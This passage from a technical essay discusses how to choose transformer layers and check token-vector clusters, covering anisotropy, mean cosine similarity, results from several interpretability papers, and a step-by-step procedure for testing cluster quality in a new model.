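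Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters, but neither gave a reliable answer, so they settled on 1,000. The exact number may not matter much. Their annotators judged that 142 of the 187 clusters they examined would still form a meaningful group if merged with a neighbouring cluster.

Later papers use the same approach for other purposes. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the clusters to explain individual predictions. It also includes the marker that represents a whole sentence in the clustering, so a cluster can consist of sentences instead of words. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses the approach as a baseline, with up to 20 occurrences per word and 400 clusters. The baseline assigns new tokens to clusters with a trained classifier, which Dalvi and colleagues had found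 more accurate than choosing the nearest centre.

The best layers for analyzing syntax may differ in models of programming code. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that clusters based on spelling are again most common in the lower layers, but clusters based on syntax peak in the early and middle layers and then level off or decline slightly.

Dalvi, Sajjad and their colleagues clustered by Euclidean distance, so their results can't show whether a high mean cosine harms clusters. Coordinates with high variance could still have influenced their clusters.

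### Intermediate and final layers in larger models

In larger models too, the last layer is often not the best. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the layers of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, on 32 tasks such as classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the model's training task.

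Skean and colleagues relate these scores to seven measures of the vectors, including entropy, the sharpness of turns between successive tokens, and stability under small changes to the text. Mean cosine isn't one of the seven, but their entropy measure partly depends on it. They compute it from the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between a text's token vectors, without subtracting the mean. For *N* vectors of length 1 with the same cosine *c* between every pair, the largest eigenvalue's share of the total is

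$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\,c}{N} \approx c$$

When the mean cosine between embeddings is 0.8, a single direction holds about 80% of their total squared length, so the entropy across directions is low. In Pythia, entropy is lowest in the middle layers, where task scores also tend to be best. This is weak evidence against the idea that anisotropy makes layers worse, because one extreme token at the start of a text can cause low entropy even when the other tokens are well spread.

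Skean and colleagues report strong associations between their measures and the task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, but these are hard to interpret. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show whether high or low values of a measure go with better scores. Neighbouring layers are also very similar, so almost any quantity that changes smoothly with depth could correlate with the scores.

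In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 tests on vision and language models. In each test, they trained a linear classifier on the average token vector from one point in the model. They tested eight points within each layer, such as the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, as well as the vector that passes to the next layer.

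For language models, the recommended vectors are the normalised ones that enter the feed-forward network at 60% of the model's depth, which is the 19th layer in a 32-layer model. On average, this fixed choice gave 86% of the improvement over the last layer that choosing the best point would have given.

Geometry might contribute to that advantage, because normalisation gives the tokens more similar lengths, so a few tokens with enormous values can't dominate the average. But geometry probably isn't the only reason layers differ. In the vision experiments, Odonnat and colleagues standardised the vectors before training the classifier, and intermediate layers still beat the last one on some datasets, such as one of simple drawings.

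The link between lower isotropy and better results is clearer for multiple-choice questions. Across models and settings, Coskun and colleagues found a correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and the change in log IsoScore at the layer where isotropy falls, so steeper drops went with higher accuracy. Removing the ten leading directions just after the drop lowered accuracy by up to 40% and destroyed the answer clusters, although Qwen3-8B rebuilt them in later layers. Removing them in the three preceding layers had little effect. The layers just after the drop, with their leading directions intact, are therefore the ones to use for studying how a model chooses an answer.

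Anisotropy alone doesn't explain why intermediate layers often do better. How much a common offset contributes is unknown, because neither Skean and colleagues nor Coskun and colleagues compared mean cosines with their results. A layer at about 50 to 60% of the depth is a reasonable place to start when clustering tokens in a new model, but this choice needs checking because the evidence comes from whole texts and last tokens.

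### How to check a new model

These checks should use the same texts and the same filtered tokens as the planned analysis, with the vectors in single precision.

1. Compute the mean cosine of each layer. Sampling pairs isn't necessary: rescale every vector to length 1, average them, and square the length of the average. A value near 1 indicates a large common offset, which has little effect on the best clusters. Spherical and ordinary k-means should then give similar results. A low value doesn't guarantee good clusters, because a coordinate with a mean of zero can still dominate.

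2. Find the coordinates that dominate similarity. Calculate each coordinate's share of the mean cosine, remove the largest few, and compare the cosines of the same pairs before and after. If *r*² stays near 1, those coordinates mostly add a constant and can remain. If it is low, inspect the tokens with the highest and lowest values. Repeat the test with the coordinates that vary most and with the leading principal components, since a dominant direction may be spread over many coordinates.

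3. Cluster several layers and check whether the clusters follow position, punctuation or vector length. If 5% of all tokens begin a sentence but 90% of one cluster's tokens do, that cluster reflects position. Removing the first token of each text or the punctuation may solve the problem. If ordinary k-means separates long vectors from short ones, rescale them to length 1 or use spherical k-means.

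4. Compare each cluster's words with the corpus word distribution, then do the same after shuffling the cluster labels among the tokens.

5. Standardise the vectors, cluster them again with the same settings, and repeat the third and fourth checks.

The fourth check can use the mutual information between word and cluster, which is the average divergence of the clusters from the corpus word distribution:

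$$I(W;Z) = \sum_z P(z)\sum_w P(w \mid z)\,\log\frac{P(w \mid z)}{P(w)}$$

Shuffling is necessary because even random clusters differ from the corpus. Suppose a word occurs five times and there are 500 clusters of equal size. Random labels will usually put each occurrence in a different cluster. The word's exclusivity in each of those clusters is 1/5, or 100 times the value expected under complete collapse.

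If the real clusters have about the same mutual information as the shuffled ones, they have collapsed. If the value is clearly higher but most clusters share the same top words, they overlap heavily but have not collapsed completely. The value can also be too high. It reaches its maximum, the entropy of the cluster labels $H(Z)$, when each word's occurrences all fall into a single cluster. Context then makes no difference to the clusters, and a static embedding might work just as well.

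A value between these extremes is promising but doesn't show that the clusters are themes, since groups of verbs or dates would also produce it. Checking how each cluster is spread across documents helps, because a theme should be concentrated in certain documents, while a grammatical group should appear in most of them. Reading some of the original sentences is still the best way to see what the tokens in a cluster have in common.

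If standardisation improves the clusters, a few coordinates with high variance probably caused the problem. If it changes little, the unwanted variation may be spread over many coordinates, or the layer may not contain the information, so another layer is worth trying. If the clusters get worse, the coordinates with high variance were probably useful, or those with low variance contained mostly noise. The standardised and unstandardised versions each need several runs with different starting centres, because a difference smaller than the variation between runs is weak evidence.

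#### Why there is no cut-off for mean cosine

No published result establishes a mean cosine similarity above which clustering fails. Thompson and Mimno's nine layers are too few to support a cut-off, and the values for the layers that clustered well are too close to those for the layers that clustered badly.

A single cut-off for mean cosine would also have to suit different analyses. RoBERTa's layer 10, with a mean cosine of 0.689, produced poor themes but was that model's best layer for disambiguating word senses. A cut-off of 0.65 would correctly exclude it from the search for themes, but would also rule it out for disambiguation.
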